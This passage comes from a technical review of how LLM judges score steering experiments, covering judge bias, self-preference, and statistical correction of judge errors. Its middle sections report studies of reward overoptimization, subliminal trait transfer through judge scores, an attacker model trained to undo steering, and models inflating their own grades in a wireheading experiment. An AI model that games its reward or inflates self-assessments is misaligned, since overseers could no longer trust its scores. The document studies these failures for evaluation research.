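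A judge from another company lacks some obvious connections to the steered model, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this overlap with CAPA, a statistic that uses the kappa formula with its own definitions of observed and chance agreement.

For multiple-choice questions, observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that they give to the right answer, and each question has n options, then:

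chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and are certain of every answer. Their chance agreement is about 65%. If they never miss the same question, they agree on 60% and CAPA is −0.15. If half of each model's mistakes are the same wrong answers to the same questions, and the rest are on different questions, they agree on 80% and CAPA is 0.42. If all their mistakes are identical, CAPA is 1. The models are equally accurate in all three cases, but one can catch all of the other's mistakes only in the first case.

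Goel and colleagues tested whether a judge's similarity to a model affects how it grades that model. They used 8,707 difficult questions that models could answer either by choosing an option or in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each of nine judges was to each of the 39 models under test. The judges then marked the models' free-text answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

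All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since an accurate model tends to resemble an accurate judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. It was lower for the larger Qwen and Llama judges than for the smaller ones (0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B), but the same for the two Gemma judges. Greater capability therefore seems to reduce the bias but not remove it.

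In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Errors shared by the two Qwen models could explain part of this reversal. If the judge has learned the same wrong answer, it will mark that answer correct even without any preference for the model's style or name.

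Goel and colleagues also report that the mistakes of leading models grew more similar as the models became more capable. That finding dates from early 2025 and doesn't cover current models, but *MA-Bench* provides a more recent hint. Its three judges agreed more with one another (kappas of 0.61 to 0.70) than with the planners' majority verdicts (0.54 for GPT-5.6, 0.43 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.34 for Claude Opus 5).

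The judges agreed with each other more than with the planners, which suggests that they departed from the planners in similar ways. If the planners' verdicts were correct and the judges' errors were unrelated, two judges should generally agree with each other less than with the planners. This isn't proof, because the planners often disagreed among themselves. The two sets of figures also come from different samples, and the planners' sample contained a larger share of the confusing mistake items.

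In steering, errors that models share matter most when one strong model writes the examples and another grades the outputs. Both might take "a caring peer" to mean a reply full of reassurance, while readers expect practical help. Switching the grader from GPT to Claude would remove any preference for GPT's own style, but the shared interpretation would remain.

### How much self-preference is earned?

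The medical study by Ansari and colleagues had no answer key to show when a model was right to prefer its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge and programming questions, where a program can check the answers. Eleven models of 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair presented in both orders.

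Models that were better at solving problems were also better judges, and they chose their own answers more often. Most of those choices were correct. On mathematics pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. On the other two tasks, the figures for the largest Qwen and Llama models were between 81% and 89%.

But when Qwen2.5-72B compared its own wrong answer with the other model's correct one, it chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in the knowledge test. Stronger models generally made this error more often than weaker ones, though the trend was less clear in programming.

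These results are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's on 100 questions, where exactly one of the two answers is right each time, and the judge's answer is right on 95. If the judge picks its own answer on all 95 and on 4 of the other 5, it is right in about 96% of the cases where it prefers itself, but it catches only one of its five mistakes.

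A judge that favours its own wrong answer may be repeating a mistake, such as an error in algebra, rather than preferring its own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the substitute just as readily, self-preference can't explain its vote. With this control, the paper found that judges' uncertainty on difficult questions caused some of the apparent self-preference across nine datasets and 16 models. Some of it may still be real, since *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models better at recognizing their own text also favoured it more.

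*MA-Bench* found that judges showed almost no preference for models from their own family. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues took the gap between two judges' scores on models from one judge's family, then subtracted the gap on models from all other families. The result ranged from −0.029 to +0.005, where a perfect brief scores 1. Pass-or-fail requirements may leave judges less room for taste than the medical study's ranking of whole answers, but the two studies differ in too many ways to test this.

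Chen and colleagues also found that having the judge write out a long chain of reasoning before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference. This may help when a judge can check its own working, but it's less likely to help with a steering concept such as "evil" or "caring", where the judge could reason carefully from the wrong interpretation.

### Safety rules, refusals and odd prose

Steering experiments often involve refusals, harmful requests or unpleasant personas, and a judge's safety training could affect how it grades them. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) studied part of this problem on unsteered text in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They tested whether 13 judges would follow a safety policy that differed from their training. The judges included general models from several companies and three models trained for safety checks.

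One altered policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources. On 779 prompts in four languages, these policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. The judges were also about as accurate without the standard policy as with it, which suggests that they were relying on their training.

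Misunderstanding the rule was only part of the judges' difficulty. They changed more than twice as many verdicts when the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2" but kept the definitions the same. Most judges could also follow an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, but the Claude models were among the exceptions and misclassified between 15% and 45% of harmful prompts unrelated to sport. Choosing a more accurate judge may not solve the problem, because judges that agreed better with human labels weren't consistently better at following a new policy.

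Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a steering vector stops a model from refusing, and counts any attempt to answer a harmful request as compliance, even a useless one. A judge that grades replies by whether they are dangerous will miss the useless attempts and underestimate the vector's effect. Neutral labels are an easy precaution, but Alloula and colleagues didn't test them on steered text.

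A judge may also refuse to grade. Qwen3.7 Plus's content filter blocked grading for two of the 302 answers in the Arabic study. The questions were about culture and language, so this low rate may not hold for harmful steered text. Filters can also be triggered mostly by particular subjects. In *MA-Bench*, the filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off nine of the briefs the model was writing, all on two of the ten scenarios.

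Even a modest number of judge refusals could distort a steering result if the judge mostly refuses to grade outputs where steering succeeded. Suppose 30 of 100 steered replies are harmful and the judge declines to grade 15 of those. A researcher who drops the missing scores will report 15 harmful replies out of 85, or 18% instead of 30%. The unsteered replies would probably lose few scores, so the measured effect of steering would shrink. Reporting missing scores separately for steered and unsteered text would expose the problem.

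Third, strong judges may mark down odd prose even when the steering has succeeded. A reply in the voice of a small child should contain childish grammar, but a judge might still deduct fluency points. In AxBench's formula, a fluency score of 0 would make the overall score 0, even if the other scores were perfect. This error would make steering look worse, while rewarding keywords makes it look better.

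The evidence for this third problem is indirect. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant cues to answers and measured how seven judges, including GPT-4.1, changed their scores. The cues included claims that GPT-4 had written the answer, or that most reviewers had found it unhelpful. Negative cues had larger effects than positive ones. This shows that judges can penalize features unrelated to quality, but a false claim about reviewers is quite different from a strange voice. A direct test would require human grades for replies that people consider both strange and successful.

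### When the judge changes or disappears

Companies eventually retire old versions of closed models, and they can change a model without changing its name. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models silently. They made all their measurements within five weeks and haven't repeated them since, so they don't estimate how much scores change over time.

Judges' results vary somewhat between runs even without a model update. At temperature 0, which should make a model's responses as repeatable as possible, agreement between repeated runs on MT-Bench was 0.958 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.932 for GPT-5.4 and 0.888 for MiniMax M2.7. So a later researcher who gets a slightly different score can't tell from one run whether the model has changed.

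Recording the judge model's exact version helps others repeat the grading, but only while the company still offers that version. Wu and colleagues named gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 as their AxBench judge, whereas Norman and colleagues list theirs only as gpt-4o-mini, a name that could later refer to a different version.

Changing judges is riskiest when a paper compares its results with published scores. The best steering vector in AxBench scored 0.543. If a new judge scored the same outputs 0.1 higher on average, an equally good new vector would score about 0.64 and look like an improvement. To avoid this, researchers have to grade both sets of outputs with the same judge, which is possible only if the earlier researchers saved their outputs or someone can regenerate them.

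Researchers can keep a copy of an open model's weights, so they can still run Gemma-3-12B, the usual judge in Robertson and colleagues' study, after Google stops offering it. With a closed judge, the best substitute is to publish the outputs and individual scores, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did for *MA-Bench*. Later researchers can then grade the same texts with a new judge and see which verdicts change, even if the original judge is no longer available.

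## What happens when steering is tuned to the judge's score?

Researchers use judges to build steering methods as well as to evaluate them. They often choose the steering strength whose outputs the judge scores highest, and some use the judge's scores as the reward in training. Both practices favor outputs that the judge overrates, so the final score can be too high even if the judge makes few errors on ordinary text.

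### Picking the best-looking strength

Suppose a researcher tries 14 equally good steering strengths, and each strength's average score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The researcher keeps the strength with the highest score, the one with the largest positive error. The largest of 14 such errors is about 1.7s on average. If every strength's true score is 0.5 and s is 0.2, the chosen strength will typically score about 0.84.

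These errors come from chance variation in the replies as well as in the grading. If scores for single replies have a standard deviation of 0.45, an average over five replies has a standard deviation, s, of about 0.2. For an average over 100 replies, s is 0.045, and the winning setting's score is too high by less than 0.08. Trying more settings increases the error slowly, to about 3.2s for 1,000 settings.

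Wu and colleagues remove this luck from AxBench by splitting each concept's ten instructions in half. The judge scores all 14 strengths on five instructions, and they report the winning strength's score on the other five. The judge's errors on the second five are unrelated to the errors that made the strength win, so they average zero instead of 1.7s.

With only five replies per strength, AxBench can by chance choose a strength that isn't the best of the 14. The split doesn't correct this, because the test half gives a fair score only for the strength already chosen. AxBench may therefore understate how well some vectors work at their best strength.

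The split also doesn't remove errors that the judge makes on every instruction. Suppose strength 1 deserves 0.8, and strength 2 deserves 0.5 because many of its replies repeat themselves. If the judge consistently gives strength 2 a score of 0.9, the researcher will choose it on the first half and see 0.9 again on the second. Strength 2 is the worse choice and its score is 0.4 too high, but the result looks reliable because the two halves agree.

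Real judges make both kinds of error. Suppose again that the 14 strengths are equally good, with s = 0.2, and that the judge also has a lasting error at each strength, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The winner's score is then about 0.38 too high on the selection half and about 0.08 too high on the test half. The 0.08 comes entirely from the lasting errors, so testing on more instructions wouldn't reduce it.

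In AxBench, lasting errors of this kind would help steering vectors more than prompting or fine-tuning, which have no steering strength to tune with the judge's scores. Prompting still scored well above every steering vector, so choosing the strength this way can't explain prompting's lead.

Luck plays almost no part in an example from Castillo and colleagues. They steered a fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B at 12 strengths, using vectors made by subtracting averages, and scored 1,000 replies at each strength. The concept score was highest at strength 6, at 1.11 out of 2, but fluency was only 0.03. At strength 0.2, the concept score was 0.50 and the text was much more readable. A researcher who tuned to the concept score alone would choose the broken text, and testing on new instructions would lead to the same choice. For their later experiments, Castillo and colleagues chose strengths by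 the harmonic mean of concept and fluency, which led them to 0.2.

### When the score becomes the reward

In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model or the steering vector to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This searches far more possibilities than choosing among 14 steering strengths. If the judge overrates replies full of keywords, the model can learn to write them, even if it rarely did before.

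Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked with reward models, which are judges that return only a number. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used its comparisons of pairs of replies to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's replies against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n replies and keeping the one that the proxy scored highest (best-of-n).

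The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the change in the gold score fitted a simple formula:

gold gain = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected replies have moved from the model's original ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

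Larger proxies led to better gold scores overall. Increasing the size of the model being optimized didn't make it exploit the proxy more, since the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Penalizing that distance had the same effect as stopping early. A researcher needs a score from something other than the proxy to know when to stop.

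Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the proxy's errors were pure noise. Let T be the variance of the replies' true quality and E the variance of the errors. If both are normally distributed and the errors average zero, then:

expected true lead = apparent lead × T / (T + E)

If T is 0.01 and E is 0.04, a reply that scores 0.4 above average is really only about 0.08 better. But a higher score still means a better reply on average, so this noise can waste effort without making the output worse. The fall in the gold score must therefore have another cause, such as errors that grow as the text becomes more unusual. Steering can also make text more unusual.

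A recent study used larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its verdicts. They sampled 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and had the gold model compare up to 300,000 pairs. They then used the proxies to pick the best replies or to give high-scoring replies more weight, without reinforcement learning. The gain in the gold score roughly followed this rule:

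gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

If the proxy was trained on M comparisons, allowing a KL divergence above about log M brings no further benefit and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the largest possible gain by only about 41%.

In the experiments, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation across proxy sizes and optimization methods. However, the theory behind it treats the quality of each reply as random and independent, so it leaves out what a judge has learned about good writing from pretraining. The rule is more relevant to a small judge that learned its task from a limited set of labels, and it isn't evidence of a limit on a capable judge that works from a rubric with no training on comparisons.

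### A small judge for training, a larger one for the results

Castillo and colleagues used two judges to test whether an adversary could undo their steering. They trained an attacker model to add a short passage to the user's instruction that would make the steered model drop the concept. A fine-tuned judge with 4 billion parameters supplied the training rewards, and GPT-5.6 Luna supplied every score in the paper. The attacker received no reward if the reply became too incoherent, so it couldn't succeed just by garbling the reply.

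In AxBench, Wu and colleagues change the instructions between tuning and testing but keep the same judge. Castillo and colleagues do the reverse, using a different judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, to grade outputs from the same ten instructions as the attacker's training samples. Changing both would guard against luck and against errors specific to the small judge.

The two judges aren't independent, because the small one learned from about 60,000 of GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings. Their concept scores had a rank correlation of 0.875 on 800 replies that the small judge hadn't seen. If GPT-5.6 Luna consistently misreads a concept, the small judge will probably learn the same mistake. The attacker can then exploit that mistake, and the final score will include it too, so the final score can reveal only errors that the two judges don't share. The 0.875 may also overstate how well the judges agree on attacked replies,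 because the attacker searches for text that the small judge scores favourably.

According to GPT-5.6 Luna's scores, the attacker undid the steering for 37 of 39 concepts when Qwen2.5-3B was steered with a prompt, and for 2 of 37 with Mancelle-3B, the researchers' own model. The small judge's errors can't easily explain the Qwen2.5-3B result, because GPT-5.6 Luna, the larger judge, also scored the concepts as absent. The Mancelle-3B result is more ambiguous, because the model may resist the attack, or the attacker may have found replies that only the small judge scored as free of the concept.

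A separate attack supports the first explanation. It optimized extra input tokens to make the steered model better at predicting replies without the concept. The optimization didn't use a judge's score, so judge errors couldn't affect it. Mancelle-3B kept 81% of its concept score, compared with 45% for the prompted Qwen model.

In all three experiments, including those in the Gao and Aouad studies, the small judge learned from the larger model that later gave the final scores. The experiments therefore show what happens when a small judge copies a larger one imperfectly, but not how much score inflation remains when both make the same mistake.

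### Preferences that pass through scores alone

A judge can influence a model without writing any of its training text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this with two small student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. In the main experiments, the judge was a copy of the student's starting model, given a favourite animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning.

The student wrote lists of invented syllables or of numbers with two decimal places, and the rules blocked the animals' names. The judge scored each list by its log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the text is under the judge model, rather than by a rubric. The student wrote eight lists for each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring lists more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. After 80 training steps, Kim and Choi measured the student's preference between two animals on 40 separate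 items.

Training changes a student in many ways that have nothing to do with animals. Each run therefore had a matching run with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that favoured the other animal. The measure of transfer, S, is half the difference between the two students' changes in preference.

The 48 experiments covered every combination of two students, two ways of creating the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two experiments failed a check on the lists before any grading. Of the other 46, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, all towards the judge's animal.

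The effects were small. In these 17 experiments, S ranged from about 0.011 to 0.082, so the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by 2% to 18% between paired students. The animal that students chose in sampled answers, which are what a user would see, changed in only two of the 12 experiments tested this way. Neither change remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

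To check that the preference was the cause, Kim and Choi repeated two of the experiments using the average of both judges' scores for each list as the reward. Averaging removed the difference between the judges but kept everything the judges had in common. The students changed as much as before overall, but the transfer disappeared.

The syllable experiments suggest how this can happen. A judge with a favourite animal gave higher scores to strings that shared letters with the animal's name. Making those strings more likely can also shift the student's preference, but only if the student's weights happen to connect the strings to that preference. A judge that is a copy of the student often gives higher scores to strings with this connection, whereas a different model usually gives them to other strings.

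Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges in the other model family in any of the 46 experiments. They also detected none when they tested two judges with 8 billion parameters, one from each family, on eight of the successful experiments. Those judges' scores did reflect the favourite animal, but through different strings. In this setting, switching to a larger model from the student's own family seemed to help as much as switching families. However, the effects were small enough that weaker transfer could have gone unnoticed.

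The same method could pass on less harmless traits. In 12 further experiments, system prompts gave the judges a preference for being rude, harsh or persuasive. Six of these experiments showed statistically significant transfer at the end of training, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. The largest effect made Qwen describe itself as harsher, but its choices changed by at most about one percentage point as a result.

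Steering researchers usually ask judges for rubric grades, not likelihoods, so the result may not apply directly. In two experiments, replacing the scores with their rank order made no detectable difference, which suggests that exact values aren't necessary. But a scale from 0 to 2 would produce many ties and so convey less information.

The experiment also shows a limit on final grading, because even a very capable judge couldn't have found the animal preference by reading the lists, which contained only syllables or numbers. Kim and Choi found it by asking the students questions on another topic. If steering was trained on a judge's scores, the final test should include prompts unrelated to the training task.

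### When a model sets its own reward

If a model being trained sets its own reward, its skill as a judge hardly matters. Suppose honest grading would earn it at most 0.8 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. Always awarding itself 1 would earn at least 0.2 more every round, whatever the quality of its work. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) prove a general version of this argument and test it. Wireheading means manipulating how a reward is measured instead of doing the task it is meant to reward.

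They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on single-digit arithmetic, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and on summarizing news articles in one sentence. They scored the answers with an external measure. For summaries this was ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference summary. The three conditions differed in whether the model graded itself and whether that grade became its reward. The last column shows how far the average self-grade exceeded the external score on summaries.

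| Condition | Model grades itself | Reward | Inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | no | external score | — |
| Honest | yes | external score | about 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | yes | its own grade | about 0.92 |

In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under an external reward. So rewarding self-grades inflated the grades and left the model worse at the task. Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral answered about 75% of arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and exploit the reward at the same time.

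Some of the 0.55 in the Honest condition may come from ROUGE, which gives a low score to a good summary if its wording differs from the reference summary's. But the Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same grading prompt and external measure, and differed only in whether the grade set the reward, so the additional 0.37 in Selfgrade is better evidence of wireheading than the full 0.92.

Africa and Ting studied only two models of similar size, and they note that larger models might not inflate their grades, or might do so more subtly. The basic incentive to inflate grades doesn't depend on size, though. An external judge removes the model's direct control over its reward, and in this experiment even a crude measure like ROUGE worked better than self-grading.

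A similar problem could arise in steering without any training. If a researcher chose the steering strength by having the model score its own outputs with the vector still active, the highest-scoring strength might simply be the one that made the model grade most leniently.

### Where a stronger judge helps

A stronger judge used as the reward has fewer errors for the model to exploit, and the Gao results suggest that this allows more useful optimization before quality falls. But training still favors outputs that exploit the remaining errors, so the judge's accuracy on ordinary text no longer shows how accurate it is on the trained model's output. A high score from that judge shows that training raised the score, but a different grader is needed to show that the output improved.

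A stronger judge can help select a better steering strength, especially where the text is starting to break down and a weak judge may miss the damage. Selecting a strength also involves a much smaller search, which leaves less opportunity to exploit the judge's errors. Any errors that remain still inflate the selected strength's score if the same judge also grades the final result, as in AxBench.

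A final judge sees the outputs only after every choice has been made, so it can't improve the steering. It is useful because nobody has selected outputs for its particular errors. In the earlier example with 14 strengths, the selecting judge's lasting errors left the winner's test score about 0.08 too high. If a final judge's lasting errors are the same size but unrelated to the first judge's, that inflation averages zero. If the two judges' lasting errors correlate at 0.5, half of the inflation remains, or about 0.04. If they correlate at 1, all of it remains, even if the final judge is a different model.

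A researcher with only one strong judge therefore has to choose between using it to select the steering strength and using it to grade the final outputs. If the goal is the best possible steered model, the judge is more useful for selecting the strength, with people or an unrelated model providing the reported score. If the goal is to find out how well a method works, it is more useful for the final grading, even though a weaker judge may select a worse strength.

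Researchers also have to keep the final grader's scores out of later decisions. If a researcher reads the scores, changes the method and tries again, the grader has become a selector. After 14 equally good versions, reporting the best one would bring back the 1.7s error, along with any lasting errors that favour the winner. Researchers can avoid this by finalising the method before the final grading, or by saving a fresh set of instructions and another judge for the last version.

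The final judge may score tuned replies lower than the tuning judge does just because it is stricter, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that tuning exploited the tuning judge. Suppose the tuning judge gives the tuned replies 0.9 and the final judge gives them 0.6. If they give untuned replies 0.5 and 0.2, the gap is 0.3 in both cases, and a difference in strictness is enough to explain it. If they give untuned replies 0.5 and 0.45, the gap has grown from 0.05 to 0.3, and tuning has probably exploited scoring errors by the tuning judge that the final judge doesn't share.

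## How can a judge be tested and corrected?

Even a judge with no role in the steering makes errors, and these errors distort the result most when they are more common on steered text than on unsteered text. Researchers can check for this difference by adding control texts that deserve a low score, or by having people grade a sample. They can also use the human grades to correct the judge's results, but a correction based on the wrong texts can make the results worse.

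### Control texts

*SAEScientist-Bench* builds controls into its score. It tests whether AI agents can find a sparse-autoencoder feature that steers Gemma-2-9B-IT towards a concept such as cats, Portuguese or tax filing. For each of 20 instructions, GPT-4o rates how far the unsteered, steered and random-vector replies express the concept, from 0 to 4, without knowing which is which. The score is then:

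steering score = 100 × (steered average − higher of the two control averages) / 4

The random vector disturbs the model without pushing it towards the concept. If it raises the average rating, GPT-4o may be giving odd text higher ratings, and subtracting the random vector's average removes that part of the gain. Suppose the averages are 0.4 without steering, 0.9 with the random vector and 2.5 with the feature. The gain over unsteered text is 2.1, but the benchmark counts only the 1.6 gain over the random vector, which gives a score of 40. Negative results count as 0.

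Because scores can't be negative, a useless feature will score slightly above 0 on average. If the three averages have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, this adds only about 0.7 points out of 100. The best agent in the benchmark scored 31.5.

A random vector doesn't reproduce the most typical fault of over-steered text, though, which is overusing the concept's own vocabulary. *SAEScientist-Bench* addresses this in its rubric. For cats, meowing, purring and litter boxes count as strong evidence, while "fur", "tail" or "independent" alone do not. GPT-4o also flags broken replies, but the flag doesn't lower the steering score.

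Researchers could test for keyword errors more directly by shuffling the words of some successful replies and mixing them with the other replies. Shuffling keeps the keywords but destroys most of the meaning. A shuffled reply may still earn a high concept score in AxBench, because the concept rubric ignores coherence, but its fluency score should be 0. A judge that often gives shuffled replies a fluency score of 1 is making the error that most inflates AxBench's overall score.

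Control texts can show that a particular feature misleads the judge, but researchers need human grades to find out how often the judge misgrades real steered replies.

### Which texts should people grade?

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still misgrade many over-steered texts. Suppose a judge misgrades 2% of readable texts and 40% of broken ones. If one text in ten is broken, the judge grades 94% of texts correctly. At a steering strength that breaks eight texts in ten, it grades only 68% correctly. When one text in ten is broken, a random sample of 100 texts would contain about ten broken ones, too few to measure the 40% error rate precisely.

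A better sample covers every steering strength, including zero, and contains texts that the judge scored low, medium and high at each strength. With five strengths, three score levels and ten texts for each combination, people would grade 150 texts. They shouldn't see the strength, the method or the judge's score. High-scoring texts from the strongest settings matter most, because their scores are the most likely to be inflated.

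Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, checked their judge partly in this way. They steered Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat towards 100 concepts, and Llama-3.3-70B labelled each reply as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted. One person then labelled 102 replies following the same instructions. The researchers picked one reply at random for each concept and added others so that every label had enough examples.

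The judge's labels matched the person's on 94% of the replies. In the table, precision is the share of the judge's labels that the person agreed with, and recall is the share of the person's labels that the judge also gave.

| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Related to the concept | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Corrupted | 0.98 | 0.96 |

These figures are good evidence that the judge could recognize broken text, because about half of the sample was corrupted. Apart from one small rounding difference, they fit a single set of whole-number counts. By those counts, the judge matched the person on 96 replies. It gave the concept label to 26 replies, and the person called none of them corrupted. With so few replies, the true share of corrupted text under that label could be as high as about 11%. The judge's "normal" label was the least reliable, with four errors in 25.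 Two of those four replies expressed the concept, so the judge may slightly understate how often steering succeeded.

The sampling rule doesn't include steering strength. This omission matters because the study's main measure is how quickly the success rate rises with strength. If the judge accepted more failures at higher strengths, the success rate would appear to rise faster than it does.

If a researcher samples replies by the judge's label, estimating recall also requires weighting each group by its share of all replies. Suppose the same counts came from choosing 25 normal, 26 concept-related and 51 corrupted replies, but the judge had given these labels to 70%, 20% and 10% of all replies. Two of the 25 "normal" replies express the concept, so the judge missed successes amounting to 5.6% of all replies. It was right about 25 of the 26 concept-related replies, which represent another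 19.2%. Its recall is therefore 19.2 out of 24.8, or 77%, while the unweighted sample gives 93%.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) describes another way to choose texts for people to grade. The method draws 20 random samples and has several other models score all the texts. It keeps the sample in which the judge agrees with those models about as much as it does on the full set. In tests on 15 datasets of unsteered text, this reduced the average error in estimates of judge–human agreement by 18.7% compared with random sampling, and people had to grade about a third fewer texts.

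*Metric Match* also did better than taking equal numbers of texts at each score level. This result doesn't count against sampling by score level in a steering study, because *Metric Match* estimates a single correlation for a whole set, while a steering study needs separate error rates for steered and unsteered text. A researcher could apply *Metric Match* to the steered and unsteered texts separately. But it uses the judge's agreement with other models as a stand-in for its agreement with people, so it may choose a poor sample if the other models share the judge's mistakes.

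Comparing the judge with other automatic scorers costs less than using human graders and can show where they would be most useful. *Genesis Steering* compared its judge with a classifier for harmful text (94.9% agreement) and with a search for refusal phrases. On 28,400 replies to harmless requests, the judge and the search agreed about refusals 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70.

Since the judge also found more refusals overall (46.3%, compared with 34.4%), it alone must have marked about 13% of replies as refusals, and the search alone about 1.5%. So in nearly all the disagreements, the judge marked a reply as a refusal although it contained no listed phrase. A person could read 100 replies from each group to see which scorer is usually right when they differ, though this wouldn't reveal errors that both scorers make.

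Among the replies to harmful requests that the judge marked as compliance, the classifier labeled about a fifth harmless. Some of these disagreements may not be errors, because a reply can try to fulfill a harmful request without containing anything dangerous.

### Correcting a yes-or-no judge

Once people have graded a sample, researchers can use the judge's error rates to correct its success rate. Let p be the true share of successful texts, t the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The share of all texts that the judge accepts, q, is then:

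q = pt + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Suppose that 30% of texts succeed with or without steering, so the steering has no effect. The judge accepts 90% of successes in both cases, but 10% of unsteered failures and 40% of steered failures, perhaps because of keywords.

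| | Unsteered | Steered | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Judge's success rate | 34% | 55% | 21 points |
| Corrected with the unsteered error rates | 30% | 56% | 26 points |
| Corrected with separate error rates | 30% | 30% | 0 |

Measuring the judge's error rates only on ordinary text and using them for both conditions makes the false gain larger. When the rates are the same for both conditions, f cancels out of the difference, leaving:

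corrected gain = judge's gain / (t − f)

For any imperfect judge, t − f is less than 1, so this correction enlarges the apparent gain. The enlargement is right if the judge errs at the same rates in both conditions, because such errors shrink a real gain by a factor of t − f. But if the apparent gain comes from a difference in error rates between the conditions, the correction makes that false gain larger.

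Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where a shared correction produced an estimate that clearly favored the wrong model. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked the answers right or wrong. In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates of that lead.

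| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

The 95% intervals for the shared corrections were entirely negative, so the wrong conclusion would have seemed statistically well supported. The corrections with separate rates had intervals about 100 points wide, which prevents a confident error but is too imprecise to be useful.

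The reason lies in t − f, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts successes and failures equally often. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Dividing its uncorrected difference of −12.7 points by 0.38 gives almost exactly the −33.0 in the table. The judge's errors had already reversed the order of the two models, and the correction made the reversed gap more than 2.5 times as large.

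None of these answers came from steered models, but steered and unsteered text can differ in the same way that two models' answers do. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning. In biology, this check would have revealed the problem. In mathematics, the two models were almost tied and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a statistically significant lead with both judges.

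Comparing J isn't enough, partly because t and f can rise together. Suppose the judge in the earlier example accepts 95% of successes and 15% of failures in steered text, compared with 90% and 10% in unsteered text. J is 0.8 in both cases. If 30% of steered outputs truly succeed, the judge accepts 39%, which the shared correction reduces only to 36%. A judge that is slightly more lenient towards all steered text produces this pattern, so researchers should compare t and f as well as J.

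### Getting more from a small sample

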